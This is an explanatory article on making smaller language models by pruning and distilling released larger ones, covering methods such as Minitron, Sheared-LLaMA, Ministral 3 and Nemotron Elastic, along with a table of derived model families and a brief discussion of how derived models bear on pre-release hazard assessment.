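# Making smaller language models by pruning and distilling released large ones

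## What does it mean to derive a small model from a large one?

Deriving a small language model from a large one means cutting parts out of a finished model and training what remains until it works well again. The large model is the parent model and the result is the derived model. NVIDIA's Minitron models, Princeton's Sheared-LLaMA and Mistral's Ministral 3 were all made this way. Their makers wanted models that answer faster, cost less to run and fit on hardware that a person can own. Even "small" is relative. Llama 2 7B is among the smaller models Meta has published, yet *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it needs 84 seconds to process about 75 words of text on one smartphone.

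### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A language model turns incoming tokens into logits by doing arithmetic with its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. With each batch of training text, the training program adjusts them slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters, so "8B" in a name means roughly 8 billion. People often call the parameters "weights", and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

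Most language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of the same shape. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, list the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that researchers have most often chosen to cut. In words, it looks like this:

```
incoming tokens
   |   each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers (embedding channels)
layer 1:    32 attention heads  ->  14,336 feed-forward neurons
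layer 2:    32 attention heads  ->  14,336 feed-forward neurons
   ...
layer 32:   32 attention heads  ->  14,336 feed-forward neurons
   |
one logit per vocabulary token  ->  probabilities  ->  next token
```

An embedding channel is one position in the list of 4,096 numbers that represents a token as it passes through the network. Attention heads let a token take in information from earlier tokens, as when "it" picks up information from the noun it refers to. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the channels.

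Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward part. A table linking 4,096 channels to 14,336 neurons holds about 59 million numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B has three such tables in each of its 32 layers, which makes about 5.6 billion of its 8.0 billion parameters. A table's size is the product of its two dimensions, so narrowing both shrinks it quickly. In a technical post, NVIDIA describes width pruning this model, which means narrowing its layers, from 4,096 channels to 3,072 and from 14,336 neurons to 9,216. Each table shrank by more than half, to about 28 million numbers, and the resulting model had about 4.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA also made a second version by depth pruning, which means removing whole layers. It removed 16 of the 32 layers and left the others at full width. Xu and colleagues count 4.5 billion parameters for that shape too. The total does not fall to 4.0 billion because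 the tables that translate tokens into channels and back keep their full size.

Both are forms of structured pruning, which removes whole layers, heads, neurons or channels and leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. Quantization, a related technique, lowers the precision of the parameters without removing any. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B needs 202.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. At sixteen bits it would need 810 gigabytes for the same 405 billion parameters.

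Sparse pruning sets individual parameters to zero and leaves the model's shape unchanged. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019) explained in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* that common hardware handles matrices with scattered zeros inefficiently. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-architecture models with half their parameters set to zero ran at almost the same speed as the full model on Google's chips. People who want a model that is small in practice will therefore usually prefer structured pruning.

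### From base model to chat or reasoning model

A base model is a network trained on general text. It has only learned to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is the later, much shorter training that turns a base model into one people can talk to.

*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's technical report on the model family of the same name, covers three sizes, each released as a base model, an instruct (chat) model and a reasoning model. To make the chat version, Mistral first trained the base model on instructions paired with good responses, using a stronger Mistral model as the example to match. The model then generated two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model predicted which one people would prefer, and Mistral trained the model towards that answer.

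Mistral built the reasoning version from the base model, not the chat version. It trained the model on examples that include long worked-out reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, first on mathematics, code and visual problems, and then on general requests, where another language model graded the answers against a checklist. Finally, it applied the same preference step, removing the reasoning before the reward model scored the answers.

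Developers usually train refusals during post-training, so a base model refuses little. Whoever derives a model from a base parent therefore decides what post-training it gets, including any refusal training. Mistral, for example, pruned its parent as a base model and then post-trained each smaller model separately.

### Four routes to a small model

Someone who wants a small model can get one in four ways.

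| Route | Starting parameters | What the model learns from | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | Text | Trillions of tokens and the computing power to use them |
| Distilling into a random student | Random | A teacher's output probabilities, sometimes text as well | A teacher that can run throughout training, and a great deal of text |
| Pruning alone | The parent's, minus the cut | Nothing further | The parent's weights and a small sample of text |
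| Pruning, then retraining | The parent's, minus the cut | Text, a teacher's probabilities, or both | The parent's weights, tens of billions of tokens or more, and a computing cluster |

People judge the other methods against training from scratch, which uses far more training tokens. *Ministral 3* cites 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 1 to 3 trillion for Mistral's own derived models.

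Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The student can start from random parameters, in which case the teacher influences it only through those probabilities.

Pruning alone is quick but gives poor results. A general-purpose model has few parts it can lose without harm, and *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) treats some loss of performance as inevitable. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, the paper behind Minitron, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to roughly half its size in four different ways. They compared each pruned model's output probabilities with the parent's, on a scale where zero means identical. Immediately after pruning, the distance was between 5.07 and 8.35, compared with 12.27 for a randomly initialised 8B model. They then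 retrained all the models on about 1.8 billion tokens, compared with 8 trillion in the parent's main training set. The distance fell to between 0.37 and 0.49 for the pruned models and to 2.34 for the random one.

A freshly pruned model performs very poorly, but it is still a far better starting point for training than random weights. This is the argument for the fourth route, which two groups have tested fairly carefully against the alternatives.

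*SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making a 23-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. With the same number of training tokens, a randomly initialized model trained by distillation averaged 61.66 on eight benchmarks, a pruned model with ordinary text training averaged 69.96, and a pruned model with distillation averaged 73.45. The parent scored 82.68. When both models were distilled, starting from pruned instead of random weights added about 12 points. For the pruned model, distillation added about 3.5 points over ordinary training.

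Muralidharan and colleagues found a different split between the benefits of pruning and distillation. They trained 4B models with equal compute, so the distilled ones were trained on fewer tokens because the teacher also had to run. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, the model trained from random weights scored 24.36 and the pruned model with ordinary training scored 24.57. Pruning plus distillation reached 37.81. Pruning alone gave essentially no gain on MMLU, but it added nearly five points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage.

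The most likely reason for the disagreement is that NVIDIA's runs were too short for an undistilled 4B model to score much above chance on MMLU. Both developers tested their own recipe on their own parent model, and in both cases the pruned and distilled model ranked first. Neither comparison counts the compute used to train the parent, which is misleading unless the parent exists anyway.

### What access each route needs

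Pruning requires the parent's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a model over the internet can't prune it. To decide what to remove, NVIDIA runs 1,024 samples of text through the parent and records how strongly each head, neuron and channel responds. It then deletes rows and columns from the parameter tables.

In principle, distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls distillation open-box when it uses the teacher's parameters, internal states or logits, and closed-box when it uses only the teacher's answers. In practice, matching full probabilities is easiest for someone who holds the weights, because logits take up so much space. Ministral 3 has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, so it produces 131,000 logits for each position in a text. At two bytes each, that is about 260 kilobytes per token of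 training text, or some 26 petabytes for 100 billion tokens. NVIDIA says logits are too large to store, so the teacher has to run alongside the student and produce them during training.

When a teacher model's interface returns only text, a student can imitate it only in a weaker way. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% probability of being the next word and "Sydney" 6%. A student trained to match probabilities learns both figures and thousands of others, while a student trained on the teacher's text gets only the word "Canberra". The weaker method can still produce capable models. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* credits it with bringing Lion, a 13-billion-parameter model, to ChatGPT's level at following instructions. But NVIDIA describes this style of distillation as fine-tuning a student that has already been pretrained, so it does little to replace the long general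 training behind that student.

A small model can be derived from a large one without the large model's training data. Meta did not publish the data behind Llama 2, so Xia and colleagues retrained Sheared-LLaMA, their cut-down version, on a public substitute. Before NVIDIA pruned Llama 3.1 8B, it briefly trained the uncut model on NVIDIA's own data to make it a better teacher on that data, a step called teacher correction. Computing power remains a barrier, though a modest one by the standards of the field. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), NVIDIA's paper on pruning models such as Llama 3.1 8B, lists 32 server nodes with eight processors each, and a university group was able to make Sheared-LLaMA.

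A model can have derived versions that its developer never planned. Princeton researchers pruned Llama 2 months after Meta published the weights, and Meta had no control over the result beyond the terms of its licence. When NVIDIA prunes Nemotron-4 or Mistral prunes Mistral Small, by contrast, the company chooses the parent, the data and when to release.

A developer cannot take back weights it has released. It can delete the download page or change the licence for future versions, but it cannot erase the copies people have already downloaded. People can therefore keep deriving smaller models from those weights indefinitely, including with methods invented after the release. In 2026, Xu and colleagues were still pruning the Llama 3.1 8B weights that Meta published in 2024.

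### Savings and hazards

How much it matters that a small model was derived from a large one depends on how much training this saves and whether the small model keeps more hazardous knowledge than expected for its size.

Muralidharan and colleagues report that deriving small models from a large one takes up to 40 times fewer training tokens for each additional model than training from scratch. Xia and colleagues report using about 3% of the computing power that training from scratch would take. Xu and colleagues also counted the parent's training tokens and gave a from-scratch model the same total. That model could match or outperform one made by structured pruning. The saving therefore depends on whether someone else has already trained the parent.

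Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, especially in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. Researchers often use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test, as a proxy for it. Larger models tend to score higher on knowledge tests, so it is hard to tell from the score alone how derivation affected a model. The useful measure is the excess over size, which is the derived model's score minus the score expected of a model with the same number of parameters trained from scratch. For example, if 4B models trained from scratch typically scored 45% and a derived 4B model scored 52% (invented figures), the excess would be seven percentage points.

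Anyone judging a large model before its release has reason to care whether small models derived from it would contain more knowledge than models of the same size trained from scratch. An assessor might count the hardware needed to run the large model as a partial safeguard, because few people own it. If derived models contain no extra knowledge, that reasoning holds up fairly well, because a misuser could learn as much from small models that other developers have trained from scratch. If they contain much more, releasing the large model also lets people make unusually knowledgeable models that run on a laptop, and the assessor would have to judge those likely descendants too.

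The case for deriving a small model gets stronger as the parent gets larger. Anyone can download the parent and rent a machine to run it, and it presumably knows more than any model cut from it, which is a fair argument against making a smaller one. Quantization also lets people run mid-sized parents on their own machines without any pruning. Mistral Small 3.1, the 24-billion-parameter parent of Ministral 3, would take about 12 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. But Llama 3.1 405B needs over 200 gigabytes even at four bits, so a small descendant would reach many people who could never run the original on their own machines.

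## Which model families have been made this way?

A Princeton group, NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral have all released language models that they made by pruning a larger one and retraining the result. The documented cases begin in October 2023, and NVIDIA made most of the models. The table lists them by the date of the paper or release. "Instruct" marks a parent model that had already been post-trained for chat before pruning.

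| Date | Derived models | Made by | Parent (owner) | Licence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, 1.3B | Princeton | Llama 2 7B (Meta) | Meta's Llama 2 licence | A competitive small model for far less computing power |
| Jul 2024 | Minitron 8B, 4B | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 15B (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Several sizes without training each from scratch |
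| Aug 2024 | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (two versions) | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Cheaper deployment |
| Aug 2024 | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | NVIDIA | Mistral NeMo 12B (Mistral) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Pruning without the parent's training data |
| Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B, 1B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Meta's Llama 3.2 licence | Running on phones and other small devices |
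| Nov 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (Meta) | NVIDIA's terms | High speed on one H100 chip |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Super 49B, Ultra 253B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (Meta) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Fast reasoning on one H100 (49B) or eight (253B) |
| Aug 2025 | Nemotron Nano 2 9B | NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 2 12B (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Long texts on one 22 GiB graphics card |
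| Nov 2025 | Nemotron Elastic 9B, 6B | NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 2 12B (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA's terms | Several sizes from one training run |
| Jan 2026 | Ministral 3 14B, 8B, 3B | Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1 24B (Mistral) | Apache 2.0 | Devices with little memory or computing power |
| Mar 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 2 9B (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | Game characters, voice assistants and home devices |
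| Apr 2026 | Nemotron-Labs-3-Elastic 23B, 12B | NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (NVIDIA) | Custom licence | Agents and chatbots, with a choice of size |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and republish the weights with few conditions. Meta and NVIDIA wrote their own licences. In the project's code repository, NVlabs' *Minitron*, NVIDIA's researchers put every Minitron model under the NVIDIA Open Model License, including the ones they pruned from Llama and Mistral NeMo. NVIDIA used the Llama weights under Meta's licence, so Meta's conditions presumably still apply to anyone who uses the Llama-derived models.

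### Models cut from another developer's weights

Xia and colleagues copied the dimensions of the two Sheared-LLaMA models from two existing models, INCITE-Base-3B and Pythia-1.4B, reasoning that the developers of those models had already found a good balance between quality and speed. They then searched Llama 2 7B for the parts that would best fit each set of dimensions.

The Princeton group made the Sheared-LLaMA models by pruning, without distillation from a teacher. After a short pruning phase, they trained each model on 50 billion tokens of public text with the ordinary next-token objective. People sometimes describe the models as distilled too, perhaps because they usually appear in lists beside Minitron.

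Llama 2 did guide the retraining in one indirect way. Xia and colleagues used Llama 2 models of various sizes to estimate how well a 1.3B model trained from scratch would predict each of seven kinds of text, such as computer code, books and web pages. During retraining, they gave the pruned model more of the kinds of text on which it fell short of those estimates.

NVIDIA released its first models made from other companies' weights in August 2024. Neither Meta nor Mistral had published the training data for the two parent models, and NVIDIA's researchers wanted to know whether their method would work without it. NVIDIA's *How to Prune and Distill Llama-3.1 8B* gives the commercial motive, which is that small models are much cheaper to deploy. Meta welcomed the work, announcing the 4B model on its own website the same month and calling NVIDIA's researchers its "partners".

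NVIDIA then moved on to much larger parents. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) cuts Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to 51 billion parameters so that it runs well on a single H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The method gives each layer its own shape, so some layers keep all their attention heads, some keep fewer, and some lose attention altogether. Xia and colleagues had avoided uneven layers because such layers slow a model down, and NVIDIA had to extend TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models, to handle them efficiently. The 51B model has 2.17 times the parent's throughput.

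In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA reports using the same method, Puzzle, on two more Meta parents to produce the 49B "Super" and the 253B "Ultra". The series also includes an 8B "Nano", which NVIDIA did not put through Puzzle. It has the same number of parameters as Meta's 8B model, so it is a post-trained Llama and is not in the table.

These cuts were mild. Ultra keeps about 62% of its parent's parameters and Super about 70%, whereas the smaller Sheared-LLaMA model keeps about a fifth. Ultra is still large, with 253 billion parameters, and NVIDIA built it to fit on one server with eight H100s.

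NVIDIA made Llama-Nemotron Super and Ultra by pruning Meta's Llama models and then training them on text written by other models. The largest source of worked reasoning was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the data included about 2.2 million of its solutions to mathematics problems. Super and Ultra therefore got their starting parameters from Meta's models and part of their reasoning skill from DeepSeek's.

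### Models cut from a developer's own parent

In seven of the table's twelve rows, the company that made the derived model also owned the parent. Minitron is the earliest of these. Muralidharan and colleagues wanted to train one large model and derive the smaller members of the family from it, whereas Meta had trained the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 separately. A developer that owns the parent doesn't have to publish it. NVIDIA still marks Nemotron-4 15B as an internal model in its list of training data for a 2026 model, although anyone can download the 8B and 4B models pruned from it.

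Meta pruned its own Llama 3.1 8B a month after NVIDIA did. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), the release announcement of 25 September 2024, Meta cut the 8B model in a single step to make the 3B and 1B models. It then retrained them with logits from two teacher models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Meta wanted models that could summarise messages or rewrite text on a phone without sending anything to a server.

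Meta built the other two Llama 3.2 models, at 11B and 90B, by adding new parts for handling images to existing Llama 3.1 text models, leaving the language parameters unchanged. Meta also pruned the 1B model again to make Llama Guard 3 1B, which checks prompts and answers for unsafe content. Pruning and quantization together reduced the file from 2,858 megabytes to 438. Meta may not have saved much training on the small Llama 3.2 models. Their model card, as reproduced by NVIDIA, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens, more than any other retraining run in the table.

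*Ministral 3* describes how Mistral made three smaller models from a 24B parent. Mistral cut the parent to 14B and retrained it, cut the retrained model to 8B and retrained that, then cut it again to 3B. The original 24B model was the teacher at every stage, so none of the models learned from a teacher that had itself been cut down. All three keep an exact copy of the parent's image-processing network, which has 410 million parameters, more than a tenth of the size of the smallest model.

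NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every earlier token. It therefore needs less computation to produce long answers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the company trained a 12B model on 20 trillion tokens, then cut it to 9B so that it could handle 128,000 tokens of text on one A10G graphics card.

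NVIDIA chose the 9B size because a 12B model doesn't fit in the A10G's 22 GiB of memory, or about 23.6 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a 12B model needs about 24 gigabytes for its weights alone, while a 9B model needs about 18. NVIDIA pruned both the base and post-trained versions of the parent, and released the two 9B models with the 12B base model and most of the training data.

NVIDIA designed several of its models to fit its own hardware: one H100, eight H100s, an A10G, and later the small Jetson computers used in robots and other machines. The company benefits when good models fit its chips, which probably partly explains why it appears in the table so often.

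### Nemotron Elastic

With ordinary pruning, each new size needs its own retraining run and its own file. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) made two smaller models in one run by placing them inside the parent, the 12B Nemotron Nano 2 reasoning model. The result is one file containing 12B, 9B and 6B models that share parameters.

They first scored every embedding channel, attention head, Mamba head and feed-forward neuron by how strongly it responded to sample text. Then they sorted each group so that the highest-scoring parts came first. Reordering does not change a network's output as long as all the parameter tables follow the same order. After sorting, a smaller model is simply the first part of each list:

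```
parts in order of importance:   1 ............................. last
6B model uses                   [-------------]
9B model uses                   [---------------------]
12B model uses                  [------------------------------]
```

Layers need different handling because their order in the network matters. NVIDIA ranked them by how much the model's logits changed when each was removed. A smaller model skips the least important layers and passes the data straight to the next layer it keeps.

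The sorted lists show what to remove first, but not how to divide a cut between, say, fewer layers and narrower ones. NVIDIA used a router for this, a set of very small neural networks with one for each kind of cut. Each one takes the target size as its input and produces a score for every permitted option, such as each allowed number of embedding channels. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

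```
p_i = exp((z_i + g_i) / t) / sum over all options j of exp((z_j + g_j) / t)
```

Here z is an option's score, g is a little random noise, and t is a setting called the temperature. Early in training the temperature is high, so the probabilities are close to even and the training program tries many shapes. NVIDIA lowers the temperature gradually until one option has nearly all the probability. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the program can adjust them a little at a time, which it couldn't do with a hard choice between keeping and dropping a neuron.

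The training program penalises the router for missing its target:

```
router loss = | cost of the chosen shape - target cost |
```

The target can limit parameters, memory or response time. The router also learns from the quality of the model's predictions, so among the shapes that meet the target, it moves towards those that lose the least quality.

For each training example, the program picks a size, 6B, 9B or 12B, and switches off the parts that size does not use. It trains the chosen size to match the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original 12B model. The three sizes share parameters, so an update that helps the 6B model also changes the two larger ones, and training must keep returning to all three. For the same reason, the 12B model in the finished file differs slightly from the one NVIDIA started with.

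After training, anyone can slice the 6B model out of the file without training it further. The run used 110 billion tokens for both smaller sizes, and the router added less than 2% to the memory needed for the largest model. The run also produced two versions of the 9B model, one with the same width throughout and one whose feed-forward layers vary in width.

NVIDIA, the developer, reports that each nested model matches or beats the best comparable models on an average of six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, although one would expect some compromise from using the same parameters in three networks.

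NVIDIA used the method again for a single size in March 2026. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026), the company describes cutting the 9B Nemotron Nano 2, which it had already cut from the 12B model. The 4B model is therefore two generations away from the network that NVIDIA trained from random parameters, although its model card also describes it as trained from scratch. The shapes of the three generations show where the cuts fell:

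| | 12B | 9B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mamba layers | 28 | 27 | 21 |
| Feed-forward layers | 28 | 25 | 17 |
| Embedding channels | 5,120 | 4,480 | 3,136 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 20,480 | 15,680 | 12,544 |

In the second cut, the router kept all four remaining attention layers and dropped about a third of the feed-forward layers. NVIDIA then quantized the result to four bits per parameter. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, the quantized model produces 18 tokens a second, up to twice the speed of the 9B model.

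### Mixture-of-experts parents

A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in a layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano, a model of this kind, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. NVIDIA released its base and post-trained weights along with the training recipe, data and code (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025).

NVIDIA has since made an elastic version of this model. The hosting company Featherless' listing, *NVIDIA Nemotron Labs 3 Elastic 30B A3B BF16* (2026), describes one file containing nested 30B, 23B and 12B models. At two bytes per parameter, that file takes about 60 gigabytes, while three separate models would take about 130.

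The method behind it appears to be *Star Elastic*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to its abstract, a developer can add nesting to a finished reasoning model in a single post-training run. The abstract also proposes a new use for the nested sizes. A fixed-size model uses the same computing power on every token, however easy, but a program with several sizes available can vary how much it uses.

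Developers can prune a mixture-of-experts model by removing whole experts as well as layers, heads and channels. In October 2025, the chip company Cerebras used a method called REAP to remove experts from other developers' models. Cerebras cut Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder from 480 billion parameters to 246 billion and GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to 82 billion, and released both. The table doesn't include these models because Cerebras did not retrain them after pruning.

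It is less clear whether NVIDIA's elastic models also drop experts. A web summary of the elastic method, *Nested Weight-Sharing Compresses Multiple Sizes into One Checkpoint*, lists experts among the parts it trims, but a secondary summary is weak evidence. Tang and colleagues' 23B model also has a mixture-of-experts parent, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and is a case of a developer pruning its own model.

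### How often outsiders do this

Five of the twelve rows in the table start from another company's weights. NVIDIA made four of those, and the Princeton group made the fifth, with a larger model of 2.7 billion parameters. Of the two, only NVIDIA started from a parent of 12 billion parameters or more. Every row since August 2025, including all of NVIDIA's, starts from a parent model the maker built itself.

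A university group pruned a released model in 2023, so computing power doesn't fully explain why so few outsiders have done it. A likelier reason is that the model's owner often releases a smaller version first or soon after. Anyone who wanted a 3B version of Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024, for example, could get one from Meta that September. Small models that other companies trained from scratch are also free to download, so pruning is worthwhile for an outsider only if they expect a clear improvement.

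The table probably undercounts outsiders. A company that prunes an open-weight model for its own products has no reason to publish a paper about it, and hobbyists often share modified models with little explanation. Research groups also make pruned models purely as experiments, as Xu and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. The table also excludes models that were not retrained after pruning, which leaves out another outsider, Cerebras.

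## How is the large network cut down?

To cut down a large network, developers have to choose the shape of the smaller one (its number of layers, heads, neurons and channels) and then decide which parts of the large network to keep. For Minitron, NVIDIA measured how strongly each part responded to sample text and tried more than a dozen shapes. For Sheared-LLaMA, a Princeton group copied the shapes from existing models and used training to find the parts to keep. For Ministral 3, Mistral fixed the shapes in advance and chose the parts with a few simple statistics.

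### Minitron: scoring parts by their activity

An importance score estimates how much a part of the model matters. Researchers have found that the most obvious score, the size of a part's parameters, works badly for large language models. A better score estimates how much the model's errors would grow without the part, but calculating it requires gradients, which take far more memory than running the model.

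Muralidharan and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. Their scores use only the parent's activations on the 1,024 text samples, meaning the numbers that each part produces for each token:

```
head score     length of the list of numbers the head outputs
neuron score   the neuron's weighted sum of the embedding channels
channel score  the channel's value after layer normalisation
```

Layer normalisation rescales the channels before each part of a layer uses them. A channel runs through the whole network, so its overall score is the sum of its scores from all the layers.

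Each part yields one number per token per sample, and NVIDIA had to combine these into a single score. The choice of formula can change which parts rank highest. Suppose one neuron responds to four samples with strengths of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another with 0, 0, 0 and 6. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But if the score is the square root of the sum of the squares, the second has the higher score, 6 against 4. Squaring therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to a few kinds of text.

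NVIDIA tried nine formulas for choosing which parts to cut, using each to reduce Nemotron-4 15B to 8B and measuring the validation loss without retraining. Validation loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions on text held back from training, and lower is better. Averaging over the tokens in a sample and then squaring across samples gave 7.18. Averaging over both tokens and samples gave 7.21 and did slightly better on a second set of text, so the two formulas performed about equally. The worst formula gave 10.55. A weak formula still did worse than the best one after 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, which suggests that retraining doesn't fully make up for a poor choice of parts.

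Layers need a different score, and NVIDIA tested two. One is based on perplexity, which is the loss turned into an effective number of choices. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens. NVIDIA removed one layer at a time and recorded how much the perplexity rose. The alternative, block importance, compares what goes into a layer with what comes out:

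```
block importance = 1 - average cosine similarity(layer input, layer output)
```

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the direction of its input scores close to zero. Block importance scores every layer in one pass over the samples, whereas the perplexity method needs a separate run for each layer. After NVIDIA removed the 16 lowest-ranked layers and briefly retrained the model, the perplexity method did slightly better, with a loss of 2.155 compared with 2.177 for block importance.

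### Trimming the tables and choosing a shape

Once the parts are scored, a program sorts them and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Removing a neuron means deleting its row or column from each of the layer's feed-forward tables. Removing an embedding channel affects almost every table in the model, because every layer takes its input from the same channels and adds its output back to them.

NVIDIA salvaged something from the heads it removed. With L heads cut to K, it changed some of the surviving heads as follows:

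```
new head i = head i + (head i - head (2K - i + 1))
```

When NVIDIA cut 48 attention heads to 24, it paired head 24, the last one kept, with head 25, the first one removed, and head 1 with head 48. Muralidharan and colleagues report that this improved accuracy.

The scores rank the parts within each group, but they don't show whether it is better to remove a thousand channels or three layers, so NVIDIA ran a small search. For the 8B model, it allowed 29 to 32 layers, 32 or 48 heads, four feed-forward widths and five channel counts. Of the 160 combinations, 15 came within 5% of 8 billion parameters. The 4B search had 240 combinations and 18 candidates. NVIDIA built every candidate and retrained each one for 400 steps, or about 1.8 billion tokens. The candidates' ranking kept changing for the first 300 steps and then became stable.

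The search used about 27 billion tokens for the 8B model and 32 billion for the 4B model, which is a lot compared with the 94 billion tokens NVIDIA used to retrain each final model. Both winning shapes kept all 32 layers, but the search could remove at most three, so this is little evidence about removing many layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA skipped the search and chose the shapes by hand, based on what it had learned. It also kept all the attention heads, because *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* found that width pruning gave better accuracy when they were left intact.

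### Sheared-LLaMA: learning what to cut

Xia and colleagues used training to select which parts to remove. They gave each removable part a mask, which is a number that multiplies the part's output. A mask of 1 leaves the part unchanged, and a mask of 0 switches it off. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 channels and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons, so the method uses about 357,000 masks. Training adjusts these masks along with the model's parameters.

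The idea came from earlier work at Princeton on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. In *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022) explained why the channel masks have to be the same in every layer. A layer adds its output to the list of channels it received, so channel 10 in one layer feeds directly into channel 10 in the next. Their method, CoFi, removed very few channels, typically cutting the number from 768 to 760, while Sheared-LLaMA cut it from 4,096 to 2,560 or 2,048.

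As in Nemotron Elastic, the choice between keeping and dropping a part has to be gradual. The training program therefore draws each mask at random from a distribution that usually gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also give values in between:

```
u = a random number between 0 and 1
s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 - u)) + log a) / 0.83)
z = 1.2 x s - 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1
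```

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, z is the mask, and training adjusts a. When log a is 0, about 12% of draws are exactly 0, 12% are exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. When log a is 5, about 95% of draws are exactly 1, and when it is −5, about 95% are exactly 0. Training can therefore turn a part off gradually.

Left to itself, training would keep every part, since more parts make for better predictions. CoFi countered this with a target for the overall share of parameters to remove, which left different layers with different numbers of heads. Xia and colleagues instead set a target for each dimension of the model. For the heads in one layer, the constraint adds this to the training loss:

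```
penalty = p x (sum of head masks - target) + q x (sum of head masks - target)^2
```

The numbers p and q are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising something under a constraint. The training program adjusts the masks and parameters to lower the total loss, and at the same time adjusts p and q to raise it. The 2.7B model has a target of 20 heads per layer. If the masks in a layer add up to 26, the penalty is 6p + 36q, and both multipliers keep growing while the excess remains, so the penalty for the six extra heads rises until the masks shrink. If the sum drops to 18, p starts to fall, and once it is negative it pushes the sum back up. Every layer has one such constraint for heads and another for neurons, and the model has one for the number of layers and one for the number of channels, so the full problem has 66.

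The two borrowed shapes compare with the parent's as follows:

| | Llama 2 7B | Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Embedding channels | 4,096 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 11,008 | 6,912 | 5,504 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 20 | 16 |

The 2.7B model is purely a width cut, while the 1.3B model also loses a quarter of its layers.

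Fixing the shape lowers quality at first. When Xia and colleagues pruned the same parent with CoFi, the resulting uneven 2.7B model had a perplexity of 7.0 straight after pruning, compared with 7.7 for the regular one. But the regular model generated 43 tokens a second and the uneven one 37. About half a billion more tokens of ordinary training closed the quality gap, and the regular model remains faster, so fixing the shape seems worthwhile.

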